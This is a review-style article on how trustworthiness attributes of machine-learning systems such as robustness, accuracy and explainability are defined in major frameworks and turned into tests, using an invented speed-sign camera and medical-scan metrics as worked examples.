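# Trustworthiness attributes of machine-learning systems, and how robustness is evaluated before release

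## Critical machine-learning systems and the step from an attribute to a test

In engineering, trustworthiness is a system's ability to verifiably meet the expectations of the people who depend on it. Nobody can test it directly, so engineers, standards bodies and regulators divide it into attributes such as accuracy, robustness, explainability and fairness, and try to turn each one into a test with a pass mark.

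Evaluating trustworthiness matters most for critical systems, those whose failure can cause death, injury, serious damage or the loss of an essential mission. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024) gives avionics, mobility, healthcare and defence as examples. All of these fields had working methods for checking software long before machine learning arrived, and most of the difficulty arises where those methods don't work for machine-learning systems.

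### Trained models and ordinary verification

A trained model is a mathematical rule that turns an input into an output. A learning algorithm builds the rule from examples. For a camera that reads speed signs, the input is an image, the output is a number such as 50, and the examples are images that people have labelled with the right answer. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels, without a programmer describing what a "5" looks like. The developer hopes that the rule generalises, meaning it also gives right answers on new images.

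Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model which no longer learns in use is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. Its errors are therefore systematic. If it misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time, and only how often such images turn up varies.

In conventional verification, an engineer can trace each requirement to a piece of design, then to code, then to a test. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, explain that machine learning breaks this traceability because training data replace the traditional design process. For example, no line of code implements the requirement "recognise a 50 sign at night". Reviewing the training program still catches some faults, but flawless training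 code can produce a model that misreads signs. The reason, according to Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well enough to program it by hand, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes, so trying to write a fuller specification is of limited help. Relying on brute-force testing is also of limited help. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues estimate that so many factors influence a camera image that a valid demonstration by testing alone could need millions of samples in the worst case.

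Whether a learned component can have a failure probability is also disputed. Civil aviation sets numerical failure limits for hardware but not for software, whose developers instead follow a more rigorous process when failure would have worse consequences. Khlaaf defends this distinction, arguing that hardware parts fail at random and at measurable rates while software fails because of its design, so applying hardware-style failure rates to software draws attention away from the real faults. Pai makes an exception for learned components, arguing that they give a fixed answer to each input but the inputs arrive more or less at random, so the long-run share of wrong answers is a meaningful probability. The two positions are closer than they look, because Pai's probability depends on which inputs arrive and how often. A wetter autumn would change it even if the model stayed the same. The probability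 therefore describes a model in a particular setting, which is why the setting needs careful treatment below.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the origin of attributes

Trust is a person's attitude, and it can easily differ from a system's trustworthiness. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition of trust as the degree of confidence that a product will behave as intended. It also cites a draft international standard that defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A driver may rely on a sign reader that fails in rain, or switch off a good one because its warnings are annoying. A survey of drivers' confidence would therefore measure trust but provide very little information about how well the sign reader works.

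The habit of splitting such a quality into attributes is older than modern machine learning. It comes from dependability engineering, the study of computing systems that people have to rely on, where a joint committee began work on common terms in 1980. The standard statement is by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and give it five attributes:

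- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, the ability to undergo modifications and repairs

Security adds confidentiality. Robustness appears only as a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to external faults. Trustworthiness was already in use as a rival term, and Avižienis and colleagues judged its goals essentially equivalent to those of dependability. They defined trust as "accepted dependence" and noted that a user may accept dependence without thinking, or even unwillingly when there is no alternative.

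Two of their ideas carry over directly. First, every real system fails sometimes, so the useful criterion is whether failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Second, a specification has to state that acceptable level for named classes of faults and a given use environment. Most of what follows is an attempt to do the same for learned behaviour. The lists of attributes have since grown to include fairness, explainability and much else, and they differ in which attributes they include.

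Naming an attribute does not yet provide a way to test it. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues concede that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict metrological sense, because a measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind. But people can place each attribute on a scale. Awadid and colleagues arrange attributes in a tree for this purpose. Broad attributes such as robustness branch into narrower ones until each leaf has something observable attached to it.

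### From attribute to decision

Eight steps lead from the name of an attribute to a decision. The table shows them for an invented case, in which a car maker wants to release a camera that reads speed-limit signs, but the company is worried about how it will perform in rain.

| Step | Meaning | The invented sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | One named component of trustworthiness | Robustness: the ability to keep a level of performance when conditions change |
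| Property | A specific, checkable statement about behaviour that stands for part of the attribute | In rain, the dashboard shows the correct limit within two seconds of the car passing a sign |
| Operational design domain | The stated conditions for which the designers intend the system | Public roads in one country, day and night, up to 130 km/h, undamaged signs, rain up to 10 mm per hour |
| Test data | Inputs from those conditions that played no part in training | 2,000 sign passes in rain, on roads absent from the training data |
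| Metric | A rule that turns test results into a number | Share of passes with the correct limit on display |
| Threshold | The value of the metric, fixed before the test, that separates pass from fail | 95% |
| Result | The value of the metric on the test data | 1,870 of 2,000, or 93.5% |
| Decision | What the responsible people do about it | No release for rain up to 10 mm per hour |

With 2,000 passes, chance alone would move the result by roughly one percentage point either way, so it probably doesn't explain the failure. The camera was right on 1,164 of 1,200 passes in light rain (97%) and on 706 of 800 in heavier rain (88%). The engineers may restrict the system to light rain, but they then need fresh recordings before they can declare a pass, because they chose the restriction after seeing the old results. The car also needs some way to detect heavier rain and warn the driver. Lowering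 the threshold to 93% would be quicker, but the engineers would be setting it to fit the result, and any result could pass that way.

Real data show why it matters to fix the metric in advance as well. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of a sign reader on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed-limit signs in construction zones. Nearly all the signs the system reported were correct (95.45% precision), but it found only 53.85% of the signs. The paper attributes the misses to conditions such as night-time rain and heavy fog. The system still caught at least one sign in nine of the ten clips. A developer who picked the metric afterwards could report 95%, 54% or 90% for the same drive.

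Pai shows one way to derive a test threshold from a safety analysis. In the example, a camera on an aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the pilots. Because the pilots' own lookout remains the main protection, the safety analysis rates a failure as minor and allows the camera to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system has time to examine twelve images and confirms a sign when at least six contain a detection. From these figures, Pai derives a limit of 10% misses on single images. To check that limit, a tester would need 26,393 independent samples, which would leave at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate is more than 1.2 percentage points from the true rate.

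A 90% detection rate per image can support a requirement of 99.98% per taxi operation if the twelve images are treated as independent, an assumption that Pai states and defends. Rain weakens this assumption, because water on the lens in one image is usually still there in the next. In the extreme case where all twelve images fail together, a 10% miss rate per image means a missed sign in one operation out of ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

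Test data can just as easily break the link between an attribute and its test. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), a study of traffic-sign recognition, uses five datasets, three of them public, and reports as a limitation that all five were collected in sunny weather. A high score on them is therefore evidence of performance in sunny weather only.

Rain also serves to introduce the vocabulary of robustness, whose exact definitions need more room than a table cell:

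- A perturbation is a defined change to an input or an operating condition, such as artificial raindrops that an engineer adds to a stored image.
- Stability is the narrower property that the output stays the same under specified perturbations. Stated for one input, it goes by the name of local robustness.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the data that trained the model and the data it meets in use, as when a model from sunny roads goes to work in a wet country.
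- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model errs. A few strips of tape on a sign could be one.
- A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation in a stated set changes the output, either absolutely or with a stated confidence.

### The operational design domain

This concept comes from automated driving. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the terrain, roads, weather and traffic around a vehicle, from the operational design domain, the subset within which engineers have designed the system to operate safely. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) defines an operational design domain for an automated driving function as a plain list of conditions: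 German divided motorways, no pedestrians or bicycles, air temperature between −20 and +50 °C, wind below about 74 km/h, speed limits up to 130 km/h, and a stated range of road friction. It sets no limit on rainfall or visibility. Friction may well be the right quantity to limit for software that plans a car's path, but a camera developer who used the same list would leave the most important condition without a limit.

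Suppose the maker of the invented sign reader had written only "rain". The camera is right 97% of the time in light rain and 88% in heavier rain. A test set with nine light-rain passes for every heavier one gives about 96%, which meets the threshold, while an even split gives just under 93%, which does not. The model, metric and threshold are the same in both tests, and nobody can show that either figure is wrong, because "rain" does not specify the proportions of light and heavier rain. The same ambiguity affects accuracy, fairness and any other attribute measured on a sample, since each figure is an average over conditions that somebody has to choose. Pai therefore treats a careful description of how often each kind of input occurs as a key part of defining the domain.

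Awadid and colleagues write that attributes can be assessed only if the operational design domain is clearly defined, and they complain that many prototypes leave it vague, as whatever the training data happen to cover. This is circular, because any condition missing from the training data then falls outside the domain, and the failures most worth finding no longer count as failures. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund and Thorsén (2025) write that a developer claims a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. A vague domain undermines the safety argument because this claim cannot be checked without knowing the context.

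European law has a real counterpart to the invented camera. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires new types of vehicle to pass a test of intelligent speed assistance, a system that shows the driver the speed limit and either warns about speeding or slows the car. On a real drive, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. The maker and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand. Besides these thresholds, the regulation specifies the required conditions: day or night, no direct blinding sunlight, undamaged signs, at least one second of clear view, and no weather that affects the visibility of signs, "e.g. fog, heavy rain, snow". A car can therefore be approved without having read a sign in heavy rain. The list attaches no number to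 "heavy", so someone would have to judge whether a test drive in steady, moderate rain met the conditions.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* is sceptical that such a description can be complete. The concept is loosely defined, ranging from the conditions people ideally expect to the ones engineers can specify, and it is unsettled whether the description belongs at the level of the whole system (rain in millimetres per hour) or of the model's input (contrast and blur in the image). Aircraft developers have the same trouble. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European aviation regulator's approach makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on how to write them. Developers use machine learning because they lack a full specification of the system's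 behaviour, but stating the conditions of use is a much smaller job. An engineer who could never write down what every wet sign looks like can still write down a rainfall limit. Such limits do not cover conditions that nobody thought to list.

General-purpose models are the hardest case. Khlaaf argues that evaluating their risk is intractable without an operational design domain, because they have too many possible applications, and recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

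### What "before release" means

A system is released when someone places it on the market, puts it into service or makes it available to users. For Avižienis and colleagues, development ends at this same point, with the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests and is ready to deliver service.

For a product such as a car, the decisive step is type-approval, when an authority accepts a design and the maker may then sell many copies of it. The evaluation covers the design, but its consequences affect individual vehicles over many years. The Commission requires speed-limit recognition to stay reliable for at least 14 years after a vehicle's manufacture.

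A machine-learning model inside an aircraft component enters service only as part of a design that the aviation authority has approved, so the evidence for the model has to fit that approval process. In *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects proof that the system performs its intended function within its declared operational domain, including robustness testing and performance monitoring. EASA's notice of proposed amendment on AI trustworthiness responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. By September 2026 the agency was moving toward such domain-specific requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares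 for More AI in the Cockpit*.

A downloadable model is released when its developer publishes the trained parameters. Copies then spread, and the developer can neither recall them nor see how people use them. Someone else may build the model into a medical device or a vehicle whose operating conditions the developer never considered. That product has its own release later, and the earlier test results apply only where the two sets of operating conditions overlap. The evaluation before publication is therefore the last one the original developer fully controls, and the one with the least defined operating conditions.

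Evaluation, unlike training, does not change the model. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues describe the usual division of the data into three independent parts. The developer trains the model on the training set, uses the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and measures the finished model on the test set. The term "validation" can be confusing, because in systems engineering it means checking that a system will do its job in its intended environment, while in machine learning the validation set is used to design the model. A developer who repeatedly uses the test set to choose between versions has turned it into a second validation set, and its score will overstate how well the chosen version performs.

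Monitoring begins after release, on inputs that often have no label. One form checks whether the system is still inside its operational design domain, because performance may drop outside it even when there is no immediate danger. The European rules for speed assistance include a simple version, in which a failure warning must light up if something other than a passing glare obscures the sensor. Monitoring catches some of the faults that testing missed, but only once a driver is on the road with them. It also catches changes that no earlier test could have covered, such as a country redesigning its signs. The Commission requires manufacturers to supply updates for that case, but the original test does not cover a system whose model has been altered by an update.

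## Which attributes the main lists name, and where they disagree

Engineers testing a system usually start from a published list of attributes, and the choice of list affects which tests they think of running. Of the six lists discussed here, two are for AI systems of every kind, one comes from software quality engineering, two are for critical systems, and one is for language models.

### The six lists

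The oldest of the main lists comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up to advise it. In 2019 the group published seven requirements. One is technical robustness and safety, and the others are human agency and oversight, transparency, accountability, privacy (together with the governance of data), fairness (together with diversity and non-discrimination), and the well-being of society and the environment. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) describes each of them. The list includes the well-being of society because it was written as ethics guidelines. A year later the group turned the requirements into a checklist for developers. *Can we measure trust?* (Delaborde, 2022) draws this checklist as a tree in which the seven requirements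 split into 19 smaller items, such as traceability, accessibility and the impact on work.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) also lists seven attributes. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six.

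On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2023 framework, called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for super intelligence, the US administration's new term for AI. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the core attributes and the overall structure, and that organisations already using the 2023 version will not need to change much. Comments are open until 8 February 2027. NIST is also working on a version for critical infrastructure that covers industrial control systems, which *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined in April.

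The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 extends an older family of software quality standards to AI. The first edition (ISO, 2023) still applies, and ISO lists the second as a draft on which voting has closed. That draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), divides product quality into nine characteristics, such as reliability, security and safety, and these into 46 sub-characteristics. Forty come from the standard for ordinary software, and the other six are additions for AI: robustness, transparency, user controllability, intervenability (whether an operator can step in to prevent harm), functional adaptability and environmental sustainability. A separate model covers quality in use, meaning the product's effects on people and their surroundings.

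Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI in critical systems, has grouped its attributes in two ways. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues sorted them by the kind of capability they describe:

- technology: accuracy, robustness, safety and security
- interaction: usability, explainability and interpretability
- ethics: respect for the law, fairness, accountability, privacy and care for the environment
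- trust intermediaries: quality assurance, audit and certification by third parties

A year later Awadid and colleagues presented six macro-attributes, their term for broad attributes that an assessor scores by combining narrower ones. These are data, information and knowledge quality; dependability; operability; robustness; explainability and interpretability; and human control. They link the six to the European expert group's seven requirements, but the match is loose. The list no longer has headings for ethics or third-party certification, and it adds one for data quality.

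For aviation, the main list is in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a 2021 white paper from the DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) research project. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) gives the white paper's properties as auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Auditability, specifiability and verifiability concern whether an authority could check the system at all. As Delaborde presented it in early 2022, EASA's framework instead has separate assessments for safety and information security, and a third, "ethics-based" assessment that contains the expert group's requirements, including technical robustness and safety.

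*TrustLLM* (2024) lists eight dimensions of trustworthiness for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The dimensions are truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Machine ethics, which concerns the moral judgements in a model's answers, has no counterpart in the lists for critical systems.

### What the lists share

The table shows where each list puts an attribute. "Heading" means the attribute is a top-level item, alone or together with another. The Confiance.ai entries are based on the 2024 version, with "dependability" taken in the older engineering sense, which includes reliability, safety and maintainability.

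| Attribute | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC 25059 (draft) | Confiance.ai | Aviation white paper | *TrustLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Heading, with safety | Under "valid and reliable" | Under reliability | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Explainability or transparency | Heading | Two headings | Under interaction capability | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Accuracy | Under technical robustness and safety | Under "valid and reliable" | Under functional suitability | Under operability | None | Heading, as truthfulness |
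| Safety | Heading, with robustness | Heading | Heading | Under dependability | None | Heading |
| Accountability | Heading | Heading, with transparency | Under security | None | Heading, as auditability | Heading |
| Reliability | Under technical robustness and safety | Heading, with validity | Heading | Under dependability | None | None |
| Security | Under technical robustness and safety | Heading, with resilience | Heading | None | None | Under safety |
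| Fairness | Heading | Heading | In a note on quality in use | None | None | Heading |
| Privacy | Heading, with data governance | Heading | Under security, as confidentiality | None | None | Heading |
| Human control | Heading | None | Under interaction capability and security | Heading | None | None |
| Data quality | Under privacy and data governance | None | In separate standards | Heading | Heading | None |
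| Maintainability | None | None | Heading | Under dependability | Heading | None |
| Society and environment | Heading | None | Under performance efficiency and quality in use | None | None | None |

Only robustness and explainability (or the related attribute of transparency) appear in all six lists. Accuracy, safety and accountability appear in five. The aviation white paper lists neither accuracy nor safety, probably because aircraft certification already requires evidence of both and the white paper focuses on what machine learning makes harder.

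Some of this agreement is only in the wording. In the draft of ISO/IEC 25059, safety includes hazard warnings and the ability to fail safely, while in *TrustLLM* it is largely about whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to talk it out of refusing. ISO/IEC 25059 places accountability under security, next to non-repudiation, so it means tracing an action to whoever performed it, which a good log file can largely do. The expert group's accountability consists of auditability and risk management, which a log file alone cannot provide. Awadid and colleagues warn that even within one project, a system engineer, a safety engineer, a data engineer and an AI scientist may each understand accuracy differently.

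Unlike the general lists, the lists for critical systems consistently have a heading for data quality and none for fairness or privacy. Leaving out fairness and privacy is reasonable for a camera that looks for signs on a taxiway, but less so for medicine. A developer of software that detects skin cancer could work through all six of Confiance.ai's macro-attributes without finding a heading that prompts them to compare error rates on light and dark skin. The ethics heading in the 2023 grouping would have prompted that comparison.

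Politics also shapes the lists. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its framework, while the committee behind ISO/IEC 25059 was adding environmental sustainability to its model. Both changes reflect what the lists' sponsors want from a system rather than a discovery about machine learning, so a regulator in one country cannot assume that a foreign list covers the same concerns.

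Outside these six, two lists of trustworthiness attributes can have no items in common. Chance and colleagues describe one from the Trustworthy Software Foundation, which includes safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security, and another by Thiebes and colleagues, which includes beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

### Where robustness belongs

All six lists include robustness, but they put it in different places. It has its own heading in Confiance.ai, the aviation white paper and *TrustLLM*. In ISO/IEC 25059 it is one of five parts of reliability, and the companion guidance on evaluating AI systems (ISO, 2024) keeps it there. NIST puts it beside accuracy, under "valid and reliable". The expert group names robustness in the title of a requirement but not among the requirement's four parts: resilience to attack and security; general safety; accuracy;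 and reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility. The group's list has no separate entry for performance in rain, and reliability is the nearest fit.

A single organisation may also change where it places robustness. Confiance.ai promoted robustness from one of several technological attributes in 2023 to a macro-attribute in 2024. NIST moved it down instead. Chance and colleagues report that an earlier NIST document on explainable AI listed robustness separately, alongside reliability and accuracy. Two years later, NIST's risk framework included it under a broader item.

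For a tester, where a list places robustness most immediately affects whether anyone sees a bad result. Suppose an assessor uses ISO/IEC 25059 for the invented sign reader and scores each part of reliability from 0 to 1: faultlessness 0.95, availability 0.99, fault tolerance 0.90, recoverability 0.95 and robustness 0.60. The average is 0.88, so the sign reader passes a reliability threshold of 0.85. It fails if a list gives robustness its own heading and the same threshold. The standard doesn't require averaging, but a summary with one line for each of the nine characteristics would hide the 0.60. A tester who works with ISO/IEC 25059 or the NIST framework should give robustness its own threshold and report its result separately.

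Where a list places an attribute also affects who runs which test. For example, an attacker can put strips of tape on a speed sign to make a car's camera misread it. The expert group puts resilience to attack under technical robustness, while NIST counts adversarial examples among security concerns. A robustness team that follows NIST could reasonably leave the tape test to the security team, which may be focused on intruders in the car's network, so both teams could finish their plans without running it.

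The lists also differ in how broadly they use the word "robustness". Chance and colleagues include how easily engineers can maintain a system, modify it and run it at a new scale, which most other lists call maintainability or flexibility. AMLAS, a guide to safety assurance for machine-learning components, uses the word more narrowly. Chance and colleagues report that it always bases a component's safety requirements on performance and robustness. A claim that a system "meets the robustness requirement" could therefore refer to a test with blurred images or to a review of how easily engineers can update the software.

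Testers can avoid this problem by relying on properties rather than headings. For example, the invented sign reader's property for rain is that it displays the correct limit within two seconds, which means the same under all six lists. A tester can write the properties first, then record which heading each one falls under in the list the regulator or customer uses. The tester can then see any property without a heading, and any heading without a property, before testing starts.

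### Counting attributes in the literature

Chance and colleagues reviewed over 60 academic papers and standards to find which attributes researchers use most for autonomous systems (robots and similar machines). They collected every term for a quality that a trustworthy system should have, grouped terms with related meanings, and counted how often each occurred. This produced eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability (how easily a regulator can verify and understand the system) and ethics. They arrange these from the most objective to the most subjective, with robustness third.

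This is good evidence that robustness is a standard part of the vocabulary, but weaker evidence about how the attributes divide, because the grouping depends on judgement. For example, Chance and colleagues count "stable" as a word for reliability. An engineer who uses "stability" to mean that the output stays the same under small changes to the input would have counted it towards robustness, changing the totals for both categories.

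McCormack and Bendechache reviewed the literature on how to evaluate the attributes. Their Google Scholar search returned 971 papers. Two researchers screened the titles independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They then read the remaining papers in full and added 14 documents by following citations. The main findings draw on 63 publications. They found that fairness had by far the most developed measures, and that surveys with developed evaluation criteria were lacking for the other six requirements.

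The search may explain part of that finding. It required each paper to match at least one of seven terms: bias, fairness, trust, explainability, ethics, governance or transparency. Robustness, accuracy, safety, security and privacy were not among them. The search would therefore have missed a paper on measuring robustness that used none of the seven terms, although citation tracing might have found it. This makes the survey poor evidence that robustness has few metrics, though it does show that fairness has many.

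The survey also cannot show that the expert group's seven requirements are the right ones. McCormack and Bendechache sorted everything under those seven because the other frameworks they examined "were either influenced by or heavily overlapped with" them. They also excluded papers that had no bearing on any of the seven, so an eighth attribute could not have appeared in their results. Because of the influence they describe, agreement between lists is not independent confirmation. Confiance.ai and EASA both built on the expert group's work, so some of the overlap between their lists and the group's is repetition.

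### Do the attributes overlap too much?

Trustworthiness attributes overlap, so separate tests may measure the same thing under different names. Awadid and colleagues call the criteria interdependent and overlapping. Mattioli and colleagues found that explainability belonged under both ethics and interaction, and admit that the programme made "an arbitrary choice". Chance and colleagues wanted independent categories, but their description of security includes reliability, which is also a category of its own. ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as maintaining the level of functional correctness, so measuring robustness requires measuring correctness too.

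The usual reply is that related quantities can still be different quantities. A person's height and weight are related, and a doctor records both. What matters is whether one attribute can change while another stays the same. Take two invented sign readers and a test set with 80% dry-weather images and 20% wet ones:

| | Dry | Wet | Overall accuracy | Drop from dry to wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 96% | 91% | 95% | 5 points |
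| Reader B | 99% | 79% | 95% | 20 points |

The two readers are equally accurate on this test set, but B loses four times as much accuracy in the rain. Someone who tested only overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. NIST similarly notes that systems in practice can be "accurate but opaque" or secure but unfair.

This reply works for accuracy and robustness, and for most pairs in the table, but less well for robustness and reliability. A reliable system performs consistently under specified conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change, so the boundary depends on which conditions the specification includes. If the operational design domain covers rain up to 10 mm per hour, a failure in light rain could count as poor reliability or poor robustness. A tester can use either label, as long as they list the failure under only one.

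Otherwise, the overlap causes harm when someone adds up the scores. Water on the lens may lower accuracy, robustness and safety together, so a total would count one fault three times. One good result on easy images could likewise raise several scores. Mattioli and colleagues point out that a weighted sum, the most common way of combining scores, assumes the criteria are independent, which they call a major limitation. NIST has said it intends to develop guidance on how its characteristics relate and trade off against each other. The overlap is therefore a strong objection to a single trustworthiness score, but a much weaker one to reporting each attribute separately.

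### Properties of a model and duties of an organisation

Another complaint is that the lists mix attributes that describe a model's behavior, such as accuracy, with attributes that describe people's conduct, such as accountability. One way to tell them apart is to imagine copying a model from one company to another. On the same test images, its accuracy, robustness and any difference in error rates between groups of people stay the same. Accountability may disappear, because the new company may keep no records and have nobody in charge of risk. Transparency may also suffer, because the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as the degree to which stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system, which depends on what the company chooses to tell them. Privacy belongs to both kinds. A model that reveals personal details from its training data will do so wherever it runs, but getting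 those people's consent to use their data is the responsibility of whoever collected it.

The first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, in March 2022, separated technical characteristics from socio-technical ones and from guiding principles. The second draft, which the US law firm DWT summarised in *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dropped the division five months later. *TrustLLM* has a similar division in practice, because it lists eight dimensions but its benchmark tests models on only six, leaving out transparency and accountability.

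Defenders of mixed lists answer that the lists describe the trustworthiness of a whole system in use, of which the model is only one part. Mattioli and colleagues write that trustworthiness also comes from the process, tools, people and governance behind a product. The introduction to ISO/IEC 25059 likewise treats trustworthiness as both an ongoing organisational process and a set of system properties, and refers readers to ISO/IEC 42001 for the process. Judging a system's properties can also depend on knowing the process behind it. For example, the invented sign reader's 93.5% in rain is meaningful only if the company kept the test recordings out of the training data. An outsider generally cannot check that by running the model and has to look at the company's records.

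That is a good reason to examine both, but not to score them in the same way. Awadid and colleagues allow for this difference. Each branch of their tree ends in an observable, which can be a metric or an "expected proof", such as a document. Delaborde considers an attribute well enough defined when developers know how to verify their own work and an external inspector knows exactly what to check. This standard suits both metrics and proofs. In 2022 Delaborde judged that reliability and accuracy had usable scores and methods, while safety, auditability and absence of bias were not yet fully defined.

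Before work begins, a tester can mark each attribute on a list as needing a test, an audit or both. Testing robustness requires test data, a metric and a threshold, while auditing accountability requires named people, records and an independent inspector. Some attributes, such as human control, need both. An auditor can confirm that an operator has the authority to stop the system, but only a trial with real operators can show whether they manage it in time.

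## How attributes other than robustness are measured

Because trustworthiness has no reference quantity, Mattioli and colleagues place each attribute on a numerical, ordinal or nominal scale. The type of scale limits what an engineer can do with the result. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) uses Stevens' theory of scales, which splits numerical scales into interval and ratio scales. The examples in the last column are invented.

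| Scale | What the values support | Suitable average | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Most common value | Type of error: missed disease or false alarm |
| Ordinal | Also higher or lower | Median | A clinician's rating of an explanation from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Also differences | Mean | The calendar date of a failure |
| Ratio | Also ratios, because zero means none | Mean | Hours between failures, or the share of scans misread |

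A threshold of "a mean rating of 3.5" is unsound because the difference between ratings of 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between ratings of 4 and 5. The threshold "at least 80% of clinicians give a rating of 4 or 5" avoids this problem because it only counts the clinicians who gave those ratings.

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, disagree about whether the word "measurement" fits every scale. Their international vocabulary states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties" and calls the equivalent process examination. A classifier's answer, such as "healthy" or "diseased", is a nominal property, so under this rule a classifier doesn't measure anything. Bilson and colleagues report that publications from NIST and from New Zealand's measurement laboratory use "measurement" for both processes, and that the committee behind the vocabulary is still discussing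 the question. The outcome matters little to a tester, because the share of wrong answers is an ordinary number with a true zero.

A more serious difficulty is that a metric may not represent the attribute it is meant to measure. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability and risk cannot be measured directly. Researchers infer them from indirect signs such as benchmark scores, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. A metric therefore needs evidence that it rises and falls with the attribute, and the metrics for the attributes below differ greatly in how much of this evidence they have.

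### Accuracy

Accuracy concerns how often a model gives the right answer. Testing it requires inputs with known answers, which for medical scans might come from biopsies. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show disease, and that a model finds 45 of these, misses 5 and raises 20 false alarms. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Model answers "disease" | Model answers "healthy" |
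|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Disease absent | 20 false positives (FP) | 930 true negatives (TN) |

The standard metrics all come from these four numbers, and Awadid and colleagues list the formulas. The last column is for a model that always answers "healthy".

| Metric | Formula | This model | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all scans | 97.5% | 95% |
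| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 69% | Undefined |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 98% | 100% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.78 | Undefined |

The model that always predicts "healthy" finds no patients, yet its accuracy is within 2.5 points of the real model's. Accuracy is therefore a poor metric when one class is rare, as diseases and failures usually are. Recall and precision are more informative because they separate the two kinds of error. Recall falls when the model misses patients, and precision falls when it raises false alarms.

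The names of these metrics are easy to confuse. Mattioli and colleagues write that a precision close to 1 means the model missed no true positives, but that describes recall. A model that raised only one alarm, correctly, and missed the other 49 patients would have perfect precision. In metrology, precision means how close repeated measurements of the same quantity are to each other. A report should therefore print the formula next to the value.

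Precision also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and specificity, reads scans from 10,000 people in the general population, 50 of whom are again ill. It still finds 45 of them but raises about 210 false alarms, so its precision falls from 69% to 18%.

The recall of 90% comes from only 50 patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so this test can't establish that the model meets a recall threshold of 85%. To narrow the interval, the tester needs more scans that show disease, because healthy scans don't affect recall. Scans that show disease are usually the hardest to get.

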